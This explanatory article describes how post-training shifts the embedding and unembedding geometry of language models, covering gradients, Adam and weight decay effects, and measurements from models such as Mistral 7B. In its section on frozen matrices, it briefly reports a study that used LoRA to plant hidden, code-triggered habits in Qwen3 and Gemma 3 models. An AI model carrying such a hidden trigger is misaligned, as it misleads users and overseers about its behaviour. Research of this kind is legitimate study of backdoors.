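# What post-training does to the embedding and unembedding geometry of language models

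## What are embedding and unembedding matrices, and how is their geometry measured?

A language model uses its embedding matrix to turn text into vectors. Each row of the matrix is the vector for one token in the model's vocabulary, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a special marker. The unembedding matrix has the same shape, and the model uses it at the end of the network to turn its final vector into a score for every possible next token. The geometry of these matrices is the arrangement of their rows, meaning the lengths of the vectors, the angles between them, and whether they spread over many directions or concentrate in a few.

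To build an assistant such as ChatGPT, developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a large text corpus. All later training is called post-training, and it teaches the model to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. Researchers compare the embedding and unembedding matrices, and the vectors inside the network, before and after post-training to find out how much it changes them. Some of the interest comes from the superficial alignment hypothesis (Zhou et al., 2023), which holds that alignment mostly teaches a model which style to answer in. Altaf (2026) writes in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* that, if this is true, one might expect alignment to make only a small, structured change to the weights.

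### The path of a token

V is the number of tokens in a model's vocabulary, and d is the number of values in each hidden state. Pythia-1B, an open research model, has V = 50,257 and d = 2,048, so its embedding and unembedding matrices each hold about 103 million numbers.

A tokenizer splits the input into tokens and replaces each one with its number in the vocabulary. For token number t, the model looks up row t of the embedding matrix E and uses it as the first hidden state at that token's position.

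The hidden state then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the hidden state, so the last layer's output is the original embedding row plus everything the layers have added. For Llama-style models, *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) lists seven matrices in every layer, four in the attention block (query, key, value, output) and three in the MLP (gate, up, down), along with two short vectors of normalisation factors.

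After the last layer, a final normalisation brings the hidden state to a standard scale and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. Write h for the result and uᵢ for row i of the unembedding matrix U. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, give the standard output step as

ℓᵢ = uᵢ · h  and  pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

The first formula gives token i's score, or logit. It is high when the row is long and points the same way as h. The second is the softmax, which turns the V logits into probabilities that sum to one. The model picks a token from these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the process repeats, starting with that token's row in E.

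At each position, the model reads one row of E but multiplies h by every row of U. This difference also affects how strongly training updates each matrix.

### Tied and untied matrices

Some models tie the two tables, using one for both jobs, so that U = E. Ofir Press and Lior Wolf recommended this in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016), after finding that it improved the predictions of the recurrent networks of the time. Tying also saves memory, and saves proportionally more in small models. In the Pythia family, which does not tie, the two tables make up 73.4% of all parameters in the 70-million-parameter model but 9.2% in the 2.8-billion-parameter model (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, 2026).

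Because the saving shrinks as models grow, tying is mostly used in small models. The Qwen3 family ties its tables at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters but not at 8 billion or above. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 as current tied models and DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 2 as untied ones. One exception is Command R+, a 2024 model with 104 billion parameters that ties its tables (Land and Bartolo, 2024, *Fishing for Magikarp*).

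A tied table serves as both the embedding and unembedding matrix, but it is mainly an output table. Lopardo and colleagues compared a tied and an untied training run of OLMo-1B by fitting a linear map between each pair of tables, then averaging the cosine between each token's two vectors. The average cosine was 0.719 between the tied table and the untied run's unembedding matrix, and 0.525 between the tied table and the untied run's embedding matrix. The same pattern held for GPT-Neo (tied) against Pythia (untied). A change measured in a tied table should therefore be interpreted first as a change to the model's output side. In a tied model, adjusting a token's scores also changes how the model represents that token when it appears in a prompt.

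### What happens in post-training

A base model continues text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows Llama 3.1 405B Base completing "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives the correct name, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an act on internet gambling and a convention on plant varieties. Lambert describes turning such a model into an assistant as a many-stage process with three optimisation methods.

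Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same next-token objective as pretraining, but on example responses that developers have written or selected. When the examples are instructions with answers, it is called instruction tuning. The model usually also learns its chat template during SFT, a format that uses special tokens to mark each turn of a conversation and its speaker.

Preference training uses judgements that one response is better than another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to those judgements and then train the language model to produce responses that score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and works on the pairs themselves. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*,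 state its loss as

−log sigmoid( β log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] )

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ the probability under a frozen reference model, and β a scale factor. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one, each measured against the reference.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the newest of the three methods. The model generates answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems or code with unit tests, and training reinforces the answers that pass.

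Safety fine-tuning trains a model to refuse harmful requests. Developers can do this with any of the techniques above by choosing examples or rewards that encourage refusal.

### Rows, hidden states and the layers between

"The geometry of a model" can refer to any of three things. The first is the rows of the embedding and unembedding matrices, which are stored weights, with one row per token in each matrix. The second is the hidden states, which are activations computed as the model processes text, so they vary with the text sampled. The third is the attention and MLP matrices in the layers between, which are also weights, but their rows do not correspond to tokens.

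Researchers apply the same formulas to embedding and unembedding matrices, hidden states, and weight updates, so it is easy to mistake a result about one for a result about another. Li and colleagues study hidden states. Altaf measures updates to the attention and MLP matrices but not to the embedding or unembedding matrices. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, measured both the unembedding matrix and the final hidden states in 108 small models trained under varied settings. The spread of the matrix's rows changed a lot with batch size and weight decay. The spread of the hidden states changed much less and correlated little with the spread of the rows. They conclude that the two "should not be analyzed interchangeably". Their models had at most 75 million parameters outside the embeddings, so the exact pattern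 may differ in larger models, but there is no general reason to expect the two to change together.

### Measures of change

The simplest measure is the norm, or length, of a row:

‖wᵢ‖ = √(Σₖ wᵢₖ²)

Land and Bartolo use it to find tokens that barely appeared in a model's training data. In an untied model, such a token's embedding row stays near its small starting value or decays towards zero. In OLMo v1.7 7B, their indicators track how often a token occurred in the training data across ten orders of magnitude.

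To see how a row has turned, one takes the cosine between its old and new versions, w and w′:

cos(w, w′) = (w · w′) / (‖w‖ ‖w′‖)

A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, and a cosine of 0 means that they are at right angles. Changes in length do not affect the cosine. For scale, Lopardo and colleagues tracked an untied OLMo-1B model early in pretraining. After 20,000 steps, the average cosine between each row and its initial value was about 0.56 for the unembedding matrix and 0.87 for the embedding matrix.

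For a whole matrix, the usual summary is the relative size of the update,

‖W′ − W‖ / ‖W‖

where the norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries (the Frobenius norm). Dividing by ‖W‖ makes matrices of different sizes comparable. *What Broke & Why* (2026) breaks this figure down by part of the network for a 14-billion-parameter model after 200 steps of reinforcement learning. The relative change of the unembedding matrix was a little over two fifths of that of the MLP matrices, and the embedding matrix changed about a quarter as much as the MLPs. For Qwen2.5-32B, *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports a closely related ratio of 0.00143 after reinforcement learning and 0.00347 after SFT, for the model's parameters as a whole.

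Counting how many weights changed is less dependable, because the count depends on the threshold used. In *What Broke & Why*, no weight moved by more than one percent of the standard deviation of its own matrix, whereas a looser criterion from earlier work picks out a "subnetwork" of 5 to 30% of the weights. The count also depends on how the weights are stored. Many models use bf16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant bits. Updates smaller than half a step in that format are lost to rounding, so a weight that looks unchanged may still have received small updates. In Altaf's first fine-tuning runs, which kept the weights in bf16, between 77 and 98% of them never changed.

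### Measures of spread

Measures of spread describe a set of vectors as a whole. A set that concentrates in a few directions is anisotropic. One test is the mean pairwise cosine, the average over all pairs of different rows:

A = (1 / (V(V − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)

A is near 0 when the rows point evenly in all directions and near 1 when they lie in a narrow cone. For a large vocabulary, A is almost exactly the squared length of the average row, after each row is scaled to length one. It therefore mostly detects a direction shared by all rows and can miss other kinds of concentration. For example, if half the rows point one way and half point the opposite way, A is about 0 even though all the rows lie on a single line.

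Singular values catch that case. Any matrix has a list of them, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which give its strength along a set of perpendicular directions. The number that are not zero is the rank. In practice trained matrices almost always have full rank, so researchers turn to softer counts. The best known is the effective rank, which comes from Roy and Vetterli (2007). Turn the values into shares p₁, p₂, … that sum to one, and compute

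effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares. With two equal shares (0.5, 0.5), the entropy is ln 2 = 0.693 and the effective rank is exactly 2. With shares (0.9, 0.1), the entropy is 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325 and the effective rank is about 1.38. Both sets of vectors occupy two directions, but the second set lies mostly along one of them.

Effective rank can be computed from shares of eigenvalues or of singular values, so two papers can report different values for the same data without disagreeing. Li and colleagues collect the hidden state of the last token for many texts, use the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, and call the result RankMe. The name comes from *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022), which studied image models and normalised the singular values. Kulkarni and colleagues also normalise singular values, for the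 unembedding matrix. The eigenvalues are squares of singular values, up to a constant, so using them gives strong directions more weight. For example, eigenvalue shares of (0.9, 0.1) correspond to singular values in the ratio 3 to 1, or shares of (0.75, 0.25). The effective rank is 1.38 from the eigenvalue shares and 1.75 from the singular value shares.

Altaf uses other related measures, including the participation ratio and the stable rank, which give even more weight to the top directions.

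| Measure | Eigenvalue shares (0.5, 0.5) | Eigenvalue shares (0.9, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank from singular values | 2 | 1.75 |
| Effective rank from eigenvalues | 2 | 1.38 |
| Participation ratio, 1/Σpᵢ² | 2 | 1.22 |
| Stable rank, 1/p₁ | 2 | 1.11 |

The choice of measure can change the conclusion. Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on instructions and examined the weight update, which is the new matrix minus the old. The update looks diffuse by one measure, since 97% of its singular values were at least a hundredth as large as the biggest, compared with 99.6% for random noise. It looks concentrated by stable rank, which was 0.097 as a fraction of the maximum, compared with 0.436 for noise. Both descriptions are correct, because the update had a few strong directions and a very long tail of weaker ones. Either number is hard to interpret without the corresponding figure for noise.

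### Same outputs, different geometry

None of these measures looks at what the model does, and a table's geometry can change a lot while the model's behaviour stays exactly as it was. The plainest case is a common shift. Add one vector c to every row of an untied unembedding matrix. Each logit becomes

(uᵢ + c) · h = uᵢ · h + c · h

and the extra term c · h is the same for every token. In the softmax it multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, which cancels. Every probability stays the same, for every possible h. Stollenwerk and colleagues use this fact in reverse: they subtract the average row after each training step, which keeps the logits small and leaves the loss and its gradients alone.

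Suppose an unembedding matrix for a two-token vocabulary has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding c = (2, 2) to each row gives (3, 2) and (2, 3). The cosine between the rows rises from 0 to 0.92, and the length of each row rises from 1 to 3.6. Each row has a cosine of 0.83 with its original value, the relative size of the update is 2.8, and the effective rank computed from singular values drops from 2 to 1.57. These are large changes, but for a hidden state of (1, 0) the token probabilities stay at 73% and 27%, because both logits rise by 2, from 1 and 0 to 3 and 2.

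This matters because the rows of real unembedding matrices share a large common component, which arises in training and accounts for much of their measured anisotropy. Subtracting the mean row before measuring removes this component. Li and colleagues centre their hidden states in the same way. Kulkarni and colleagues define their measures on the raw matrix, so a common shift affects their results.

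The cancellation has limits. In a tied model, the shift also moves every input vector, which changes what the layers above receive. The cancellation is also no longer exact if the model applies a nonlinear function to the logits before the softmax. Gemma 2, for example, passes each logit ℓ through 30 · tanh(ℓ/30) to keep it between −30 and 30.

Besides shifting the rows of U, one can apply any invertible linear map to them without changing the output probabilities, as long as the hidden state goes through the matching inverse map. In a numerical check in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), 100 random combinations of map and shift on 1,000 hidden states changed no probability by more than 3.43 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is within the computer's rounding error. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this freedom to choose a map that makes inner products correspond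 to meaning. The angle between two tokens' rows therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, which the output probabilities alone don't determine.

In a whole network, the earlier layers have to supply the transformed hidden state, which rules out most such maps but not rotations. *ARO* (2026) explains that rotating the embedding matrix, every layer and the unembedding matrix together leaves the model's function unchanged. A rotation does not change row lengths, pairwise cosines or singular values, but it does change the cosine between a row's old and new versions, so Lopardo and colleagues had to fit a map before comparing separate training runs. Without one, the average cosine between the tied table and the untied unembedding matrix was 0.014.

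Post-training starts from the base model's weights, so the two models share coordinates and can be compared directly, as long as the base is the right one. Altaf found that the released SFT version of OLMo 2 1B has a cosine of 0.00 with the main release of the base model across all 112 attention and MLP matrices. Its actual base seems to be a checkpoint on a side branch, with which it has a cosine of 0.995. The difference between the SFT model and the main release had a stable rank of 0.077, close to the 0.080 for the difference from the side-branch checkpoint, so stable rank alone would not have been enough to detect the mistake.

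Conversely, a measure can stay nearly constant while the model gets much worse. Altaf added random noise, scaled to the size of a real post-training update, to a model's weights. The effective rank of the weight matrices hardly changed, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 60% to 5%.

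## Which token vectors does post-training push, and how hard?

At each step of post-training, the optimiser computes the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights the other way. For the unembedding matrix, this gradient has a short exact formula, so we can work out which rows should move before looking at any trained model.

### The gradient on an unembedding row

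Take one position in a training text, with final hidden state h and correct next token t. SFT minimises the loss L = −ln pₜ, which can also be written as

L = −ℓₜ + ln Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

Row uᵢ affects this loss only through its own logit, ℓᵢ = uᵢ · h. The derivative of the second term with respect to ℓᵢ is exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ), which is just pᵢ, and the first term adds −1 if i is the target. The derivative of ℓᵢ with respect to uᵢ is h. Multiplying the two gives

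∂L/∂uᵢ = (pᵢ − 1[i = t]) h

where 1[i = t] is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token. Since the optimiser moves against the gradient, the target's row moves towards h, and every other row moves away from h in proportion to its probability. If the model already gives the target a probability of 99%, the pull on its row is only 0.01h.

This example uses a vocabulary of three tokens, a hidden state of h = (1, 1), and B as the correct next token. The last two columns show the effect of one step of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1.

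| Token | Row | Logit | Probability | Gradient | New row | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 2 | 66.5% | (0.665, 0.665) | (0.933, 0.933) | 61.0% |
| B (target) | (1, 0) | 1 | 24.5% | (−0.755, −0.755) | (1.076, 0.076) | 29.8% |
| C | (1, −1) | 0 | 9.0% | (0.090, 0.090) | (0.991, −1.009) | 9.3% |

C's probability rises slightly even though its row moved away from h, because A lost more. The three gradients add up to zero. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) points out that this holds for any vocabulary, because the probabilities sum to one.

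### The gradient on an embedding row

A token's embedding row gets exactly zero gradient from a batch that doesn't contain the token, because the model never looks the row up. When the token is present, attention carries its information forward, so the loss at every later position can contribute to the row's gradient.

In SFT, developers usually compute the loss only on the response. A prompt token's embedding row still gets a gradient from that loss. The marker that ends a response is a target, but in a single-turn example its embedding row gets no gradient because nothing comes after it.

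| Where the token occurs in the example | Embedding row | Unembedding row |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Gradient from the response's loss | Push away from h at every response position |
| Inside the response | Gradient from the rest of the response | Pull towards h where it is the target, push away elsewhere |
| Only as the final token | No gradient | Pull towards h at the end, push away elsewhere |
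| Nowhere | No gradient | Push away from h at every response position |

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, trained several small base models on Korean text and checked which entries in the embedding and unembedding matrices received gradients. In the five untied models, between 35 and 51% of the embedding entries never received a gradient, while every unembedding entry did.

The size of the gradient on an embedding row also depends on the row's length. The network's first normalisation rescales the vector, so a small change to a short row has a large effect. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*. In models that replace some attention layers with gated recurrences such as Mamba, a row of almost zero length can produce a gradient large enough to overflow its number format, and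 the training code then sets every gradient in that step to zero. This happened in about 20% of the steps when they trained Nemotron-3-Nano-4B on Telugu. Ordinary transformers avoid the problem as long as other tokens come before the one with the short row.

In a tied model, each row receives the sum of its input and output gradients, so every row is always updated. Liu and colleagues surveyed 291 open models for tokens that the tokenizer can produce but whose embedding rows have a norm below one millionth. They found such tokens in 67 of the 190 untied models and in none of the 101 tied ones. The output gradient keeps tied rows from shrinking to near zero, but it also lets post-training move the row of a token that never appears in its data.

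### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has no given target. The model samples a token y, and the trainer computes an advantage A, which measures how much better the whole response scored than expected, for example compared with other responses to the same prompt. The simplest policy-gradient loss is −A ln p_y, so the gradient is the one from SFT multiplied by A:

∂L/∂uᵢ = A (pᵢ − 1[i = y]) h

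A positive advantage has the same effect as SFT on the model's own output. A negative advantage reverses every sign, so the sampled token's row moves away from h and all other rows move towards h. If the model in the example above samples B and the advantage is −1, the row of A is pulled towards h with weight 0.665 and the row of C with weight 0.090. Most of the probability that B loses therefore goes to A, which was already the most likely token.

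Averaged over the tokens the model might sample, the gradient is

−pᵢ (Aᵢ − Ā) h

where Aᵢ is the average advantage after sampling token i and Ā is the average over all tokens. In SFT, a token that never occurs in the responses gets a push away from h at every position. In reinforcement learning, the push on a token that the model never samples changes sign with the advantage, so if advantages average out to about zero, much of it should cancel.

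Practical methods add clipping and often a penalty for moving away from the starting model. These change the coefficients in the gradient, but for any loss computed from the softmax probabilities, including the DPO loss, the gradient for each unembedding row at each position is still a multiple of the hidden state h, and the multiples sum to zero across the rows.

### How Adam enlarges small gradients

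Developers rarely use plain gradient descent for language models. The most common optimiser is Adam, which keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of its square, and changes the weight by

Δw = −η m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant. (Adam also corrects both averages for their start at zero.) If a weight has the same gradient g at every step, then m = g and √v = |g|, so the step has size η|g| / (|g| + ε). That is close to η for any gradient much larger than ε. The table shows the step as a share of η.

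| Gradient size | ε = 10⁻⁸ | ε = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 100% | 91% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 99.9% | 9% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 91% | 0.1% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 9% | 0.001% |

In the three-token example, A's gradient is about seven times as large as C's, but the first Adam step moves both rows equally far. The row changes also no longer sum to zero. In each coordinate, B moves by η and A and C each move by η in the opposite direction, so the average row shifts by η/3, away from h.

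Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk show that the same thing happens in pretraining. Plain gradient descent leaves the average row where it started, while Adam moves it, because v is much smaller for rare tokens than for common ones. In a tied 125-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the average row was 82% as long as a typical row. Using one value of v for all rows reduced this to 3%. The differences in v therefore explain much of the component that unembedding rows share, which Stollenwerk and colleagues likewise attribute to the output side of the model.

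In post-training, this effect should be strongest for tokens that rarely appear in the responses. Their gradients are tiny but always point along h, and hidden states at different positions have a lot in common. Han and colleagues tested this by continuing the pretraining of three models on Korean text. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, 85,143 of the roughly 152,000 tokens never occurred as a target. A single direction accounted for 66 to 81% of the total squared change in the absent tokens' unembedding rows, compared with 3 to 13% for frequent tokens. The absent tokens' rows also moved 2.5 to 4 times as far.

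The formula predicts that this shared direction is opposite to the average hidden state. The cosine between the predicted and actual directions, ignoring sign, was 0.40 for Qwen2.5-0.5B on Korean and 0.65 for Pythia-1.4B on mathematics. Both values are far above chance (about 0.03 or less) but below the 0.7 standard that Han and colleagues set in advance, so the formula only partly predicts the direction. Korean is a severe test for models trained mostly on other text, and English instruction data might produce a weaker drift.

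The constant ε limits the drift only if it is large enough. In the same study, the median √v was between 10⁻⁸ and 8 × 10⁻⁸ in the unembedding matrix and several hundred times larger in the layers, so the usual ε of 10⁻⁸ does little to limit the drift. Han and colleagues raised ε to 10⁻⁴ for the unembedding matrix alone. The models then lost 39 to 68% less of their ability to predict their old kinds of text and learned Korean about as well as with the usual ε.

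Training setups use different values of ε. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on the OLMo 2 models, notes that some popular code bases use 10⁻⁵ by default, and that lowering it to 10⁻⁸ made early pretraining faster and more stable. For a weight with a steady gradient of 10⁻⁷, the step would be 1% of η with ε at 10⁻⁵ and 91% with ε at 10⁻⁸. Two developers could therefore fine-tune the same model on the same data and get quite different drift in rare tokens. Shrinking the steps for small gradients can also be unwanted. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) describes large models whose MLP gradients shrink to the size of ε, so that the weights barely learn.

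This arithmetic overstates how much ε slows a row over a whole training run. *Replaying the Same Gradients at a Different ε* (Kyo, 2026) followed the unembedding row of one token that occurs four times in a small transformer's training corpus. Raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ reduced the row's movement, but the row still moved 5 to 8 times as far as the formula predicts from the original run's gradients. One likely reason is that when a row moves less, its token keeps a higher probability, so the row continues to receive larger gradients.

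### Weight decay

AdamW, the usual version of Adam, also multiplies each weight by (1 − ηλ) at every step, where λ is often 0.1. A row with no gradient keeps its direction but shrinks, and after T steps its length is

‖w_T‖ = ‖w₀‖ · (1 − η₁λ)(1 − η₂λ) ⋯ (1 − η_Tλ)

Liu and colleagues checked this on OLMoE-1B-7B, whose training data is public. The learning-rate schedule implies that an unused embedding row should shrink by a factor of roughly e²⁶ to e²⁷. Of the 251 near-zero rows, 250 have lengths between 3.2 and 3.5 × 10⁻¹², which fits that estimate.

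Post-training is usually too short, and its learning rate too low, for weight decay to matter much. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and λ = 0.1, weight decay shrinks an idle row by 0.5% over 5,000 steps. Han and colleagues turned weight decay off in two of their models and found no clear effect on forgetting.

In longer runs with higher learning rates, weight decay can noticeably change token vectors that receive no gradient. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, added 32,000 tokens to a Nemotron model and set the gradients of the old vectors to zero so that only the new ones would train. Weight decay still changed the old vectors by about 4% over 8,000 steps. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, fell to 34%, not far above chance. Raj and colleagues blame the weight decay and now restore the old vectors from a saved copy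 after each step. However, the new vectors were also changing during the run, so weight decay may not explain the whole drop.

Weight decay in pretraining also affects how large a later change is relative to the weights. OLMo 2 was trained with weight decay on the unembedding matrix but not on the embedding matrix. *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches* (Nakatsuka and Kubo, 2026) found that the typical size of an entry in the embedding matrix of OLMo 2 1B grew from 0.068 after 40,000 steps to 0.153 after 300,000. The same update to the embedding matrix would therefore be less than half as large, relative to the weights, at the later checkpoint.

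### Why unused tokens become alike

The rows of absent tokens also move closer to each other. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, prove a version of this as their Lemma 4.1. Let i and j be two tokens that never occur as targets in the training data. Suppose that the final hidden state is never longer than r, and that training uses gradient descent, on all the data or in batches, with a penalty of strength λ on the squared size of the weights. After one step, the new rows satisfy

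‖uⱼ′ − uᵢ′‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ + ηr²p) ‖uⱼ − uᵢ‖

where p is the highest probability that the model gives to either token at any position in the data. The rows are certain to move closer whenever r²p < λ.

The proof subtracts one row's update from the other's. The penalty multiplies the gap between the rows by 1 − ηλ. The other term is η(pⱼ − pᵢ)h, averaged over the data. The two probabilities have the same denominator, so they differ by at most p times the difference between the logits. The logits differ by at most r times the gap, and multiplying by h adds another factor of r.

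The conditions are realistic for language models. The final normalisation bounds the length of h, and a well-trained model gives very low probabilities to tokens it never has to produce. For example, a normalised vector with 2,048 coordinates has r² = 2,048, so if λ is 0.1, the condition holds when p is below about 0.00005.

With a small learning rate, the gradient term narrows the gap, although the lemma allows for the worst case, in which the term widens it. Of two absent tokens, the one with the higher logit has the higher probability, so the gradient pushes it away from h more strongly. This may be why Lazić and colleagues saw the rows converge even without a penalty. They trained small tied transformers on logic problems with 100 tokens held out, using AdamW, an optimiser the lemma does not cover. The rows of the unseen tokens became much more similar to each other than those of the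 seen tokens, especially in models with a final normalisation. Lazić and colleagues also report unusually similar rows for the unused tokens in Gemma 3.

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and λ = 0.1, the penalty closes only 0.5% of the gap in 5,000 steps. Large similarities between unused tokens in a released assistant therefore probably come mostly from pretraining, and finding out what post-training added requires comparing the assistant with its base model.

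### Training with both matrices frozen

Developers can also avoid all of these effects by freezing the embedding and unembedding matrices. The most common way to do this is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to selected matrices, usually those in the attention and MLP blocks.

This can work because a logit depends on the hidden state as well as on the row. The gradient of the loss with respect to h is

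∂L/∂h = Σᵢ pᵢuᵢ − uₜ

In the three-token example, it equals (0, 0.575). The earlier layers can make B more likely by lowering the second coordinate of h, without changing the rows.

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to give Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models thousands of hidden habits, such as bringing up basketball whenever a prompt contains a certain code. Their adapters changed every linear layer "with the exception of embedding layers", which excludes the embedding matrix but may or may not exclude the unembedding matrix. The experiment shows that LoRA can add new behaviour to models that already follow instructions, but it does not test the step from base model to assistant.

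Han and colleagues come closer to that test. They trained base models on Alpaca, a set of English instructions with answers, and on its Korean counterpart, KoAlpaca, while freezing one part of the model at a time. The table shows how much freezing each part changed the model's learning, measured by the fall in its loss on held-out examples. The first figure in each cell is for English and the second is for Korean.

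| Frozen part | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen2.5-0.5B (tied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unembedding matrix | −1.2%, +3.0% | +0.1%, +0.5% | −3.1%, −3.9% |
| Embedding matrix | 0.0%, +1.1% | +0.2%, +0.5% | same table |
| Attention matrices | −1.0%, −0.7% | −0.5%, +0.4% | −1.5%, +0.1% |
| MLP matrices | −5.8%, −23.1% | −3.7%, −16.3% | −15.4%, −26.3% |

Freezing either vocabulary matrix raised the loss little or not at all. Freezing the attention matrices had just as little effect, so the result does not show that the vocabulary matrices are especially unimportant. It suggests that the rest of the network can usually compensate for one frozen part, unless that part is the MLPs. The models were small, and loss on instruction data is only a rough measure of how good an assistant is.

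Another experiment used LoRA to train two models on Korean text, with the unembedding matrix either frozen or trainable. Training the matrix did not help either model learn more, but it increased forgetting 23-fold in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 16-fold in TinyLlama-1.1B. The learning rate was ten times the one used for full fine-tuning, which exaggerates the forgetting.

These experiments are good evidence that a model can learn to follow instructions without changing its vocabulary matrices. They do not show that full fine-tuning leaves those matrices unchanged, since it gives every unembedding row a gradient at every step, whether or not the change is useful. Freezing may also work less well when a chat template uses tokens that the base model never learned. Liu and colleagues found near-zero embedding rows for some of the chat markers in Kimi-Linear-48B-Base, and freezing the embedding matrix would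 leave those rows near zero.

### Predictions

The gradients and the optimiser lead to several predictions about full fine-tuning, which one can test by comparing a post-trained model with its base:

- In an untied model, the embedding rows of tokens that never occur in the post-training data should keep their direction exactly and shrink slightly at most. Nearly all unembedding rows should move, except where rounding erases the small updates.
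- The unembedding rows of tokens missing from the responses should move together, roughly opposite to the average hidden state. Subtracting the average change should remove much of this movement.
- Tokens that the responses use often but the base model did not expect, such as the marker that ends a turn, should show large changes of their own that differ from the shared drift.
- In a tied model, tokens missing from the data should drift too, and this should change how the model reads them in prompts.
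- Reinforcement learning should cause less shared drift than SFT for the same number of steps and the same learning rate, because the push on unsampled tokens keeps changing sign.

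## How far do the vocabulary matrices of released models move?

Developers often release a base model together with a post-trained version, usually called the instruct or chat model. Anyone can subtract one set of weights from the other, but few researchers have published this comparison for the embedding and unembedding matrices. In the published comparisons, nearly all token vectors move, but most stay close to where they were. In some models they move further than a reader would expect from the headline figures.

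### Token vectors in Mistral 7B

The most direct measurement comes from *Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer*, in which Minixhofer, Ponti and Vulić (2024) trained a small network to predict the embedding and unembedding rows that a language model would need for a new tokenizer. They trained it for the base model Mistral-7B and wanted to use its predictions in the instruct version too, which works only if the two models' token vectors are compatible.

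The rows of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1's embedding and unembedding matrices, which are not tied, have a reported average cosine similarity of 0.986 with the same rows in the base model. The corresponding figure reported for the mean embedding vector is 0.174, which probably means that a typical row has a cosine of 0.174 with the average row. If so, two unrelated rows would have a cosine of only about 0.03.

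A cosine of 0.986 is a larger change than it sounds. A row with this cosine between its old and new versions has turned by almost 10 degrees. If its length is unchanged, the difference between the two versions is about 17% of that length, since the squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 − 2cos, which is 0.028 here.

The average could also come from very different patterns. Every row might have a cosine near 0.986, or 1.4% of the rows (about 450 out of 32,000) might have turned by a right angle while the rest stayed still. One matrix might average 1 and the other 0.972. The gradients predict more movement in the unembedding matrix than in the embedding matrix, but a single average over both can't show whether this happened.

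Minixhofer and colleagues also replaced the instruct model's embedding and unembedding matrices with the base model's and changed nothing else. The model's score rose from 7.33 to 7.48 on MT-Bench, a set of two-part questions on which another language model rates each answer from 1 to 10. The same swap in TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat, a smaller untied model, raised the score from 5.5 to 5.7 (Appendix G of the paper).

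| Token vectors in the chat model | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 7.33 | 5.5 |
| The base model's | 7.48 | 5.7 |
| Predicted for the GPT-2 tokenizer by the trained network | 6.56 | 4.0 |
| Predicted for the GPT-2 tokenizer by FOCUS, an older heuristic | 5.03 | 2.7 |

The two small rises are probably noise. MT-Bench has 80 questions with two answers each, so if the ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the standard error of a model's score is about 0.2. The last two rows of the table also involve a change of tokenizer, but they show that the benchmark can detect poor token vectors, so a large loss from the swap would have been visible.

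So these two models answered MT-Bench questions about equally well without post-training's changes to their vocabulary matrices. This agrees with the freezing experiments of Han and colleagues, in which small models learned from instruction data with either matrix fixed. Some of the change may have had no effect anyway, since the softmax cancels any shift that all unembedding rows share.

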